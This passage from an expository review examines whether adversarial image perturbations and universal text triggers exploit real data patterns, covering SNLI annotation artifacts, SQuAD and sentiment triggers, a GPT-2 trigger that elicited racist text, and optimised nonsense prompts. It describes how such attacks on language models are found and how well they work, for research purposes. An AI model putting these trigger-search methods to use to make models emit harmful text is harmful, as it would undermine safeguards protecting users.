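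Park and colleagues also shifted each perturbation horizontally and vertically before adding it to the images, wrapping the edges around so that nothing was lost. Ordinary perturbations stopped working after shifts of more than eight pixels, with the network choosing the target class only 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Universal perturbations kept part of their effect after much larger shifts.

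People also recognise a bird wherever it appears in a picture, and Park and colleagues count this as another way in which universal perturbations resemble human vision. But their own explanation makes the result less surprising. A universal perturbation has to work on both a photograph and a shifted copy of it. If the network treats a shifted picture much like the original, moving the perturbation over the photograph has the same effect as moving the photograph under the perturbation, so a shifted perturbation should still work. This argument applies to any universal perturbation, whether or not its pattern predicts anything in real data.

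### What a new network learns from them

Universal perturbations look more like real objects, so we might expect a new network to learn more from them. Park and colleagues tested this by repeating the random-class version of the wrong-label experiment, in which only the perturbations match the labels. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

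| Images and limit on the perturbation | Ordinary perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes, Euclidean length 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 8/255 per pixel | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations fail on some images, so the researchers kept only the successes and reduced the ordinary set to the same size. They conclude that universal perturbations do exploit non-robust features, but to a much smaller extent than ordinary ones. (They also found that universal perturbations transfer less well to other networks.)

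The researchers then varied how many images had to share a perturbation:

| Images sharing each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

(The last figure is below 23.2% because these runs used one fixed set of training options, whereas the main result is the best of several.)

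Much of the useful signal disappears by 16 images, but recognisable shapes become obvious only at about 64. A perturbation's resemblance to a bird is therefore a poor guide to how much a network can learn about birds from it.

A network trained on perturbations shared by two images reached 57.1% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for ordinary perturbations of half the length. If sharing only gave each image a smaller part of the permitted change, the two figures should be about the same. Park and colleagues suggest that a shared perturbation has to interact with different fragile features in each image, which changes what it can contain. Making the images more alike did not help much. Accuracy was 23.9% when all the images used to compute a perturbation came from one broad class, and 27.1% when they came from one narrow class, such as terriers.

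### Could the new network have memorised the patterns?

The low scores may be misleading. If the same pattern appears on many pictures labelled "bird", a new network can fit the labels by recognising that exact pattern. It would then do badly on pictures of real birds even if the pattern contained good evidence of birds.

Networks do take such shortcuts. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) added faint patterns to CIFAR-10 images but kept the correct labels, so a network could have ignored the patterns and learned from the visible objects. They trained networks on these images and tested them on unaltered ones. A "helpful" pattern pushes an existing network towards the true class.

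| Pattern added to the training images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.62% |
| Helpful, different for each image | 61.35% |
| Helpful, one for each class | 13.58% |
| Adversarial, one for each class | 9.40% |
| Random noise, one for each class | 10.12% |

One fixed pattern of random noise per class was enough to reduce the network to guessing, even though the patterns had nothing to do with the classes. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) points out that the task is easy because a simple linear classifier can tell such patterns apart. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) likewise reports that networks trained on images with separable patterns learn only the patterns and do poorly on clean images. The effect varies with architecture, and the random patterns did not produce it in DenseNet-121.

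The helpful patterns came from a network trained on real photographs, so they may well have contained some real evidence about the classes. Yet their score was 13.58%, hardly better than noise. So when one pattern is used for a whole class, we can learn almost nothing from a low score about how much useful evidence the pattern contains.

Park and colleagues used a less extreme design, with a new universal perturbation for each batch of images. They knew of the worry about repetition, and found that using more distinct perturbations raised accuracy only slightly. They also randomly shifted, cropped and recoloured the training images, because networks trained without these changes overfitted.

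These checks rule out the crudest form of memorisation, in which the network learns a short list of patterns, but it could still have learned a shortcut based on what all the patterns for a class have in common. Separately computed perturbations for "feline" looked much alike, and penalising similarity mostly rearranged the same shapes. Adding more near-copies of a pattern would make little difference to a network that had learned to detect it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had called their universal perturbations diverse because they barely overlap pixel by pixel, but Park and colleagues doubt that this is the right measure of diversity.

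Another of their experiments, run for a different purpose, suggests that the low score does understate the signal. They froze the last-layer features of a network already trained on ordinary photographs, then used the universally perturbed images to train only a linear classifier on top. A frozen network cannot develop a new detector for the perturbations. The classifier reached 36.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs with features from the attacked network, and 35.0% with features from a separately trained copy. Training a whole network on the same perturbed images gave only 26.5%.

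The frozen networks had an advantage because they had already learned from correct labels. But the separately trained copy was not used to make the perturbations, so it could reach 35.0% only if the perturbations tended to activate features associated with the correct class. The images therefore contained more usable evidence than the network trained from scratch had extracted. Park and colleagues did not report the same test for ordinary perturbations, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 26.5% and 78.7% comes from shortcuts.

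Universality does no harm in Kumano and colleagues' theory of learning from perturbations, in the simple two-class setting where every perturbation towards a class is the same vector. The second network has a linear decision boundary, so it cannot respond to the pattern without also responding to real images that partly match it. A deep network can respond to the whole pattern and ignore partial matches, which would explain why repeating the same perturbation does much more harm in practice.

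### Leaked robust features

The kind of leak that Goh found with ordinary perturbations could also have made these scores too high. They are only 23% to 27%, which is low enough for such leaks to matter. Park and colleagues note that even a ResNet-18 with random, fixed features can exceed 30%.

One check used the fixed-class version of the experiment. Accuracy reached 19.1%, lower than the 26.5% with random labels but still well above guessing. A second check repeated the frozen-feature test with an adversarially trained network and got 22.3%, compared with 36.9% and 35.0% for ordinary networks. Robust features alone brought the classifier close to the original 26.5%, which suggests a considerable leak of those features. Features from ordinary networks also picked up evidence that the robust ones missed.

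The researchers' third check was to amplify the perturbation. If it consisted of weak robust cues, an adversarially trained network should respond once those cues became strong enough. An ordinary network chose "bird" more often as they amplified the "bird" perturbation, but the adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength they tried. It did respond to a larger universal perturbation computed specifically for it.

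These checks support the claim that universal perturbations contain some useful, fragile features of the data. The fixed-class result is the clearest evidence, because robust cues should have lowered that score. The bird's head is visible to people when magnified, but it belongs to a pattern that a robust network does not respond to. So fragile features are apparently not always incomprehensible, and some may be familiar shapes that are too faint to notice.

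### Controlling a model and predicting a label

An ordinary perturbation has little effect on the network without its image, but a new network can learn a great deal about the target class from it. A universal perturbation determines the network's output when added to almost any photograph, but a new network learns much less from it. Zhang and colleagues use "feature" to mean the power to control the output, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use it to mean a correlation with the correct label in the data, so a pattern can be a strong feature in one sense and a weak one in the other.

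The random patterns that Tao and colleagues planted are an extreme case. Networks trained on them appeared to depend on them completely, yet the patterns predict nothing in ordinary photographs. This shows that a pattern's control over a network is no evidence that the pattern is predictive in natural images. It does not show that perturbations that were found rather than planted are equally meaningless.

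The sea lion perturbations of Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion. If such a perturbation contained a strong, general pattern of sea lions, other networks should also have classified the perturbed images as "sea lion". A perturbation made on ResNet-152 changed 42% to 55% of the labels assigned by four other networks, but at most 1.6% of their labels were "sea lion". The target class transferred at a substantial rate only between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, at 14% in one direction and 45% in the other. Whatever made one network classify the pattern so strongly as a sea lion was mostly specific to that network or its close relatives.

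A universal search may favour such patterns because it needs a signal to which the network responds strongly on every image, and the strength of that response need not match how well the pattern predicts the class. A feature that is slightly more common in pictures of birds helps a classifier that combines many such clues, but it is too weak to override a picture of a truck. An attack on a single image can still use weak clues by combining whichever ones suit that image.

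The feature view therefore applies only partly to universal perturbations of images. These perturbations contain real predictive patterns, probably more than the score of 23.2% reflects, but those patterns have not been shown to account for most of the perturbations' power to fool models. None of these tests measures how much models rely on the patterns.

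## What triggers for text classifiers and question answering reveal

Researchers have to train new networks on a faint pixel pattern to find out whether it predicts a class, but they can check a word by counting how often it appears with each label. Wallace and colleagues used such counts to analyse their triggers. Their results are the best evidence from language that triggers expose patterns models learned from data, although the evidence is much stronger for natural language inference than for question answering or sentiment.

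### Words that give away the answer

The inference triggers target models trained on SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true (entailment), one possibly true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found that workers took similar shortcuts. To write a contradiction, they often used a negation or claimed that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They also often mentioned cats, probably because many captions described dogs. To write an entailment, they replaced a specific word like "guitar" with a general one like "instrument".

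Because of these habits, a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses, and it labeled 67.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network in the same way, and it reached 69.0%.

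To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) \;=\; \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here p(w, c) is the share of hypotheses that contain word w and have label c, while p(w) and p(c) are the shares with that word and that label. Suppose there are 300,000 hypotheses, 100,000 for each label. A word appears in 3,000 of them, and 2,700 of those are contradictions. Then p(w, c) is 0.009, p(w) is 0.01 and p(c) is 1/3, so the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is 0.99. A word that appeared equally often with every label would have a PMI of 0, and one that appeared only in contradictions would have the maximum PMI of log 3, about 1.10.

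A word that appeared only once, in a contradiction, would also have the maximum PMI. To avoid this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the count of every word with every label. In the example, this lowers the common word's PMI only slightly, to 0.93, but lowers the rare word's to about 0.01.

### Triggers made by counting words

Wallace and colleagues searched for single words to put in front of the hypothesis. The table shows some of their results for the Decomposable Attention model, which matches words between the two sentences without regard to word order.

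| Correct answer | Word added | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5% | 0.2% | Contradiction (99.4%) |
| Entailment | sad | 89.5% | 0.5% | Neutral (94.2%) |
| Neutral | nobody | 79.7% | 8.5% | Contradiction (91.5%) |
| Neutral | sleeping | 79.7% | 15.8% | Contradiction (84.0%) |
| Contradiction | joyously | 84.8% | 70.9% | Neutral (29.0%) |
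| Contradiction | impress | 84.8% | 63.8% | Neutral (36.0%) |

They then ranked every word in SNLI by its PMI with each label. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word. All ten of the listed triggers towards contradiction, including "cats", "aliens" and "zombies", ranked above the 97th percentile, as did eight of the ten towards neutral. The exceptions were "underpaid", at the 75th percentile, and "adoptive", at the 27th. (Models receive words as vectors in which related words lie close together, so a rare word like "adoptive" might work because it resembles "siblings", which ranked very high.)

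In a more convincing test, Wallace and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They chose words with a high PMI for contradiction, without searching against the model, and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. Accuracy on entailment fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". If triggers worked only through accidents of one set of trained weights, we would not expect words chosen from counts to work as triggers.

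"Tv" also helps with the worry that triggers change what a sentence means. Unlike "nobody", it can't turn the hypothesis into a denial.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested phrases that leave the correct answer unchanged. When they added "and true is true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the accuracy of six models fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. With "and false is not true", which contains a negation, it fell by another 3 to 10 points. Grammatical phrases that preserve the answer can therefore reduce accuracy substantially, especially if they contain a negation. Accuracy still fell much less than with "nobody", so part of that word's effect may come from changing the meaning. The comparison is rough because the models and the dataset were different.

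### How much the models depend on such words

"Nobody" is a powerful trigger but is rare in ordinary hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues found it in 0.1% of contradictions, compared with 3.2% for "sleeping". Poliak and colleagues counted "Nobody" 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" 108 times, which would make "nobody" far more common than 0.1%. The difference may be due to capitalization, since "Nobody" usually starts a sentence. By either count, the word appears in fewer than one contradiction in fifty, so deleting it everywhere would barely affect a model's accuracy.

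Giveaway words as a group matter much more. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The Decomposable Attention model scored 92.4% on the easy pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones. ESIM, the other model that Wallace and colleagues used to find their triggers, scored 92.6% and 71.3%. This suggests that both models rely on the giveaway words, though the hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons. Both models still scored far above chance on the hard pairs, so they must also use the premise.

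Triggers reveal only the strongest of these clues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, looked for weaker ones with a statistic that also takes account of how often a word occurs:

$$z \;=\; \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 for SNLI. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has the highest possible unsmoothed PMI but a z of only 2.4. If another word occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions, its PMI is near zero but its z is 5.7. With 28,000 words to test, Gardner and colleagues' threshold is about 5, so only the second word would count as an artifact.

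Many ordinary words passed this test, such as "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment. Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained model one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly tied to it with the 50 most weakly tied. The strongly tied words raised the model's probability for the label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may treat the same words differently in full sentences. But the result suggests that models learn many clues too weak to work as triggers.

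### Why a fixed word rarely produces "entailment"

Wallace and colleagues found triggers that changed models' predictions from entailment to contradiction or neutral, but they largely failed to find any that changed predictions to entailment. They suspect that models predict entailment mainly from word overlap between the premise and hypothesis. A fixed trigger can't match the words of every premise, and in most pairs it adds a word that the premise lacks, which reduces the overlap.

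Checking whether all of a hypothesis's words appear in its premise does help predict entailment in these datasets. Gururangan and colleagues found this complete overlap in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI, compared with 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis with complete overlap is therefore an entailment about 96% of the time. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs with complete overlap were entailments and 261 were not.

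McCoy and colleagues then wrote pairs for which the rule gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including versions of the two models that Wallace and colleagues had attacked. The models nearly always answered "entailment", and in most cases they got fewer than 10% of these pairs right, where guessing would give 50%.

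Contradictions might also be hard to flip because they already contain giveaway words. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, tested the triggers on ELECTRA-small, a newer model:

| Correct answer | No trigger | Random word | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

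In their count, the five words most closely tied to contradiction occurred 312 times in total, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. They argue that an added word can flip a contradiction only if the sentence lacks such giveaways. They did not test this directly by comparing contradictions with and without giveaway words.

Both explanations fit the table. Random words do much harm only to entailments, as we'd expect if any additional word weakens the overlap. Few words are tied to entailment, so an attacker also has little to use. In Wallace and colleagues' rankings, only five of the ten triggers towards entailment were above the 95th percentile, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd.

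How well contradictions resist a trigger depends partly on the trigger's length. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used eight words instead of one, and accuracy on contradictions fell from 79.8% to 23.0%.

The failure of triggers to push models towards entailment also shows a limit on what we can learn from triggers. Universal triggers can expose only patterns that an attacker can add to every input in the same form. Word overlap is one of the patterns these models use most, but a search for universal triggers can't find it directly, because no fixed string can create it in every input.

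### Useful within the dataset, useless for the task

"Nobody" is a useful non-robust feature of SNLI by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because it predicts the label and an attacker can reverse that correlation by adding the word to other sentences. But their definition measures usefulness within one data distribution, and SNLI's distribution includes the habits of the people who wrote it.

The link between negation and contradiction weakens or disappears when researchers collect the data differently. *IndoNLI* (2021) describes an Indonesian inference dataset with hypotheses by both lay writers and experts. The three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negations in the lay writers' part, but only one was in the experts' part. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes pairs built from right and wrong answers to questions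 about films, in which negation words were no longer typical of the non-entailments. Poliak and colleagues examined five datasets in which people judged sentence pairs but did not write the hypotheses. On three of them, a hypothesis-only model did no better than always choosing the most common label.

An artifact therefore helps a model predict labels only within the dataset. "Nobody" is part of a real pattern in how SNLI's writers make contradictions, but that pattern doesn't help decide whether one sentence follows from another.

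More data from the same writers would not remove the pattern. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a task with two labels, in which a word has no real connection to either. Suppose that a writer thinks of sentences at random, but discards a fraction r of those that combine the word with one of the labels. Among the remaining sentences with the word, the share with the other label is

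$$p \;=\; \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The share is 67% if the writer discards half of these combinations and 91% if the writer discards 90%. The share does not depend on the number of sentences, so a larger dataset only makes the estimate of the bias more precise. Artifacts differ in this way from weaknesses caused by overfitting, which more data can reduce.

It is not always clear which patterns are artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" follows from "dog", so a model that ignored every word tied to a label would miss some correct inferences. Gardner and colleagues take the stricter view that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should reveal the label, and all such correlations are spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word is more common in positive reviews, so a system for sorting reviews should use it. But a competent reader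 would not decide by that word alone, because it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Whether "amazing" is a useful feature or an artifact depends on whether the aim is to sort typical reviews or to test understanding.

(Hypothesis-only models are still a standard way to measure such clues and to train other models not to use them, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).)

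### Triggers that imitate the right kind of answer

In SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, a model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and marks the words in the paragraph that answer the question. Wallace and colleagues put a trigger in front of every paragraph. To make each trigger, they chose a false answer and then searched for words to put around it. For "who" questions, the trigger was "how ] ] there donald trump ; who who did", with "donald trump" as the false answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the model marked exactly the false answer.

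The table shows success rates against a model called BiDAF. The "new answer" column gives the rates for triggers with a different false answer, such as "jeff dean", but otherwise the same words.

| Question and false answer | Full trigger | False answer alone | New answer, same surrounding words | Surrounding words chosen by PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who: "donald trump" | 48.3% | 13.8% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
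| When: "january 2014" | 44.0% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 29.1% |
| Where: "new york" | 46.7% | 16.9% | 49.2% | 19.9% |
| Why: "to kill american people" | 31.6% | 0.6% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

The false answer does much worse without the words around it, and those words also work with other answers of the same kind. The model has apparently learned what the text around an answer to a "who" or "where" question looks like, and the trigger resembles that text.

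Wallace and colleagues tested whether the triggers work by matching the type of question. They cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the model is strongly biased towards text that fits the type of question.

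This near-total success exaggerates how much the model depends on question type in normal use. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) also trained BiDAF on SQuAD. The model's answers were exactly right for 67.9% of full questions, but for only 30.7% when it saw just the first four words of each question and 7.0% when it saw just the first word. The model therefore needs the rest of the question to find most answers. Without it, nothing in the question favours the true answer over the trigger, and a trigger full of words like "who" and "where" is the best match available.

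Sugawara and colleagues also found that BiDAF did better when the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. Some triggers may work partly by increasing this overlap. Every "who" question contains the word "who", so repeating it in a trigger increases the overlap with all of them, whereas no fixed word can match every premise in SNLI.

Word counts alone explain these triggers less well than the SNLI ones. Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure how strongly each word within four words of an answer was associated with each type of question. "Because" had the highest PMI before answers to "why" questions, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But "bani" and "evergreen", which appear in one of the "when" triggers, never occurred near an answer to a "when" question. The researchers also built 20 triggers for each type of question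 from the ten words with the highest PMI, but even the best were only slightly more successful than the false answer alone.

The triggers may still contain a data feature, because PMI treats each word separately and ignores order. When the researchers shuffled the words of another set of triggers, the average success rate fell from 31.6% to 1.7% for "why" questions, but only from 34.4% to 27.8% for "who" questions. The "why" trigger may depend on a sequence that often introduces a reason, such as "known because:", which a count of single words would miss. Some other words in the triggers look like quirks of one model, since deleting them made the triggers more successful against a different model.

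The pattern behind these triggers is useful for the task, unlike the one behind "nobody". A "when" question needs a time as its answer, so a model should look for one. The model errs by selecting a time unrelated to the rest of the question.

### "Zoning tapping fiennes"

The sentiment triggers are the hardest to explain. Wallace and colleagues attacked a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. "Comedy" might suggest a positive review, but "zoning" and "tapping" have no obvious connection to negative ones.

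Part of the explanation is that Wallace and colleagues had barred obvious sentiment words from the search. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same search method on the same collection of reviews and found triggers that did contain such words. On positive reviews, the trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless" cut accuracy from 91.0% to 8.6%. The strongest triggers therefore seem to use patterns that do express sentiment. But they also change what the text says, so it's debatable whether the model is wrong to call the review negative. Barring these words makes the attack fairer but rules out the triggers that are easiest to understand.

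The meaningless triggers could still contain a data feature. Song and colleagues report that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear an average of 14 times each in the dataset, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. "Fiennes" is an actor's surname, and it might have appeared mostly in reviews of films that critics disliked. With so few examples, such a pattern could easily be due to chance. If a word appears 14 times, 10 of them in negative reviews, its z is only 1.6. A model that learned a chance pattern would have overfitted, and the word would not predict the sentiment of new reviews. Wallace and colleagues did not report PMI rankings for the sentiment triggers, so it is unknown whether the words correlated with sentiment in the training data.

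The words may also have no correlation with sentiment. Training data provide little guidance on how a model should respond to rare words, so it could respond strongly to an unusual combination of them. Interference between stored features might have the same effect, but nobody has tested this on these triggers. The clearest candidate for a bug is the string "u^{b", which Wallace and colleagues found for a model that reads words character by character. It cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. Reviewers almost certainly never wrote this string, so it can't have predicted anything in the data, although some of its characters might resemble parts of real words.

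### Fluent triggers

Song and colleagues found triggers that were closer to normal English by searching among the outputs of a text generator, and they excluded sentiment words. One of these triggers, "The accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. A trigger with the same number of words from the older method cut it to 15.5%. In a survey, people judged 44% of texts with the more fluent triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for real text.

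Most of the effect therefore remains when the triggers contain no strange strings. "Accident", "forced" and "empty" do not express opinions about a film, but they have unpleasant associations, so the model may have learned that such words are more common in negative reviews. This would be a data feature, though confirming it would require word counts from the dataset.

Fluent triggers are also more likely to change the correct label, because they can make claims of their own. On SNLI, "some black women taking the photo last month" reduced accuracy on entailments to zero. If the premise does not mention these women, a careful reader might also decide that it no longer entails the hypothesis. Arockiaraj and colleagues used a language model and grammatical patterns to find fluent sentiment triggers, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". These reduced accuracy on positive reviews to as little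 as 4%, but they did so by adding a real opinion to the reviews.

A more recent attack is harder to explain by the habits of one group of writers. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, optimised a single string of 4 to 10 tokens on five tasks at once, including sentiment, inference and physical reasoning. The targets were small general-purpose language models that answer by choosing a label word such as "yes". The researchers barred the label words from the string and corrected for each model's tendency to prefer certain labels even without a question. They also penalised strings to which the model assigned low probability. The resulting strings lowered accuracy across the tasks. Artifacts like the link between "nobody" and one label in one dataset are unlikely to explain this result. The string could instead disrupt how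 the model processes the prompt, without containing evidence for any particular answer.

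## What nonsense strings do in generative language models

Researchers can count how often a word occurs with each of a text classifier's few labels. They can't do this for a generative model, which continues a text one token at a time and has no labels. To find out whether a string that looks meaningless to people carries meaning for such a model, they alter the string, examine the activations it causes, or train other models on it. They have found that many such strings contain recognisable pieces of meaning. But the strongest evidence comes from strings chosen to preserve a meaning, whereas triggers are chosen to cause errors.

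### The GPT-2 trigger

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues looked for a trigger that would make GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text whatever the user had written. They attacked the smallest version, which has 117 million parameters. The six-token trigger they found is mostly gibberish but ends with the name of a racial group. They read 100 texts that the model generated after the trigger. Of these, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement, and 98 were offensive, about race, or both. The same trigger made a version of GPT-2 about three times as large produce explicitly racist text 58% of the time.

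The group's name alone does not explain this. When Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-2 just the name, only 2 of 100 texts contained explicit racism. The trigger still worked when they replaced the name with that of another group. The gibberish therefore contributes to the effect, but they could not explain how.

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) tested the trigger's four words in all 24 possible orders. Only six orders produced coherent racist text, and the group's name came last in five of those six. When they replaced the name with 100 random English words, only five of the words led to problematic text. At least for this trigger, the effect of the gibberish seems to depend on a suitable last word.

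### Triggers as positions in a space of meanings

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers (768 in the small GPT-2), and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Subhash and colleagues suggest that the search for a trigger finds a string whose numbers are close to those of the racist text it is meant to produce, so the model continues the string as it would continue racist text.

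To test this, they collected ten groups of sentences, including variants of the trigger, the racist text used to find it, other racist text, sentences about climate change, and positive sentences about racial groups. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer activations over the tokens of each sentence, then applied UMAP, a method that compresses many dimensions into a few while trying to keep neighbours together. The triggers landed close to both kinds of racist text and further from the positive sentences. This contrast matters because the trigger names a racial group and so might have landed near any text about race.

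Two other triggers, one meant to produce flat-Earth claims and the other anti-vaccination text, fit the account less well. Both were close to the intended kind of text but also to text that argued the opposite, and the model sometimes produced the opposite view. Both triggers contain words about their subject, so they may have steered the model towards a topic rather than an opinion.

Three triggers are also a small sample, and Subhash and colleagues caution that compressing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture. Their choice of the final layer is another problem, because a model uses that layer's activations to choose the next word. Two texts that lead to similar continuations will therefore tend to be close together there, so the closeness they measured could partly reflect the fact that the trigger works without explaining why.

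### The parts of a nonsense prompt

Researchers have learned more from strings that imitate a known prompt. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) found that they could replace many ordinary prompts with unintelligible ones that make a model behave similarly. These strings are not universal triggers, because each one replaces a single prompt. But researchers know exactly what effect each string is meant to have, which makes it easier to find out what each token does.

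Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied such prompts in six language models. For the model they describe in most detail, they had 208 nonsense prompts of ten tokens, each of which made the model produce one particular continuation. They deleted and replaced tokens to see which ones mattered:

- In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation at all.
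- They could almost never delete or replace the last token, which usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation.
- Some earlier tokens were keywords that only related words could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
- Others were fillers. The prompt needed some token in that position, but many unrelated ones would do.

In a few cases, changing a keyword changed the output to match. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one nonsense prompt, the continuation changed from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, and the same was true of the original token in 48%. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) describes similar associations, such as the token "wiki" in strings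 that make a model write Wikipedia text.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then ran the same tests on ordinary sentences from Wikipedia. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens without changing the model's continuation, and the last token was again the most important. Shuffling the words disrupted ordinary prompts about as much as it did nonsense ones. They conclude that nonsense prompts work because of how language models process text in general. If so, these prompts meet one condition of the strong feature view, that a model uses the same patterns on ordinary inputs.

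Other studies have found signs that models process nonsense differently from ordinary text. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports differences at every stage of processing and suggests that the model it examined had accidentally developed a separate pathway for such text. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, looked for that pathway in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell nonsense prompts from the ordinary prompts they imitated, using only a few of a model's activations. It could hardly tell ordinary prompts from random tokens, so gibberish alone doesn't explain the difference.

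However, a difference in activations does not show that the model relies on it. Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If nonsense prompts depended on a separate pathway, removing these activations should have affected them more than ordinary prompts. In most layers of most models, it affected both about equally. The internal predictions for the two kinds of prompt also became much more similar in the last few layers. The models seem to reach similar outputs from unusual activations without using a separate pathway.

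### Nonsense versions of ordinary text

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim about nonsense strings, the claim that strings people cannot read contain features many different models can use. Its title adapts that of Ilyas and colleagues' paper.

They define an "unnatural" version of a text as a string from which language models can reconstruct the original. If S is the original text, they look for the string

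$$S' \;=\; \arg\max_{x} \; \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here x is a candidate string, M is one of the models used in the search, and t is a task such as translating x into plain English. P_M(S | x, t) is the probability that M answers with exactly the original text, S. The search starts from the words of S, shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks, and keeps changes that make S easier to recover.

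The resulting strings look chaotic but keep much of the original vocabulary. For example, the unnatural version of a sentence about an invented company's share price still contains "stock", "price", "last", "20%" and the company's name, mixed with fragments of code and German.

Duan and colleagues then asked models questions in plain English about passages in unnatural form. One set of passages described things that do not exist, so models could not answer from memory. The other was 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions that cannot be answered just by finding the right keyword. They used two models in the search and tested the same strings on five others, including GPT-4o. For comparison, they tested the shuffled starting text.

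| Models and passages | Original text | Shuffled words | Unnatural version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models used in the search, invented facts | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Other models, invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Models used in the search, mathematics | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Other models, mathematics | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The unnatural versions were much more useful to the models than the shuffled words, so the search added or arranged something the models could use. They also worked on models that played no part in the search, so an accident of one model's weights can't explain their effect. Strings that defeat chat models' safety training, by contrast, transfer unevenly.

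But the other models could answer more than half of the questions about invented facts when given only shuffled words. The mathematics problems are a better test because a model has to know how the quantities are related. On those, the other models lost more than a third of their accuracy when given the unnatural versions instead of the original text. The strings preserve much of the meaning, but not all of it.

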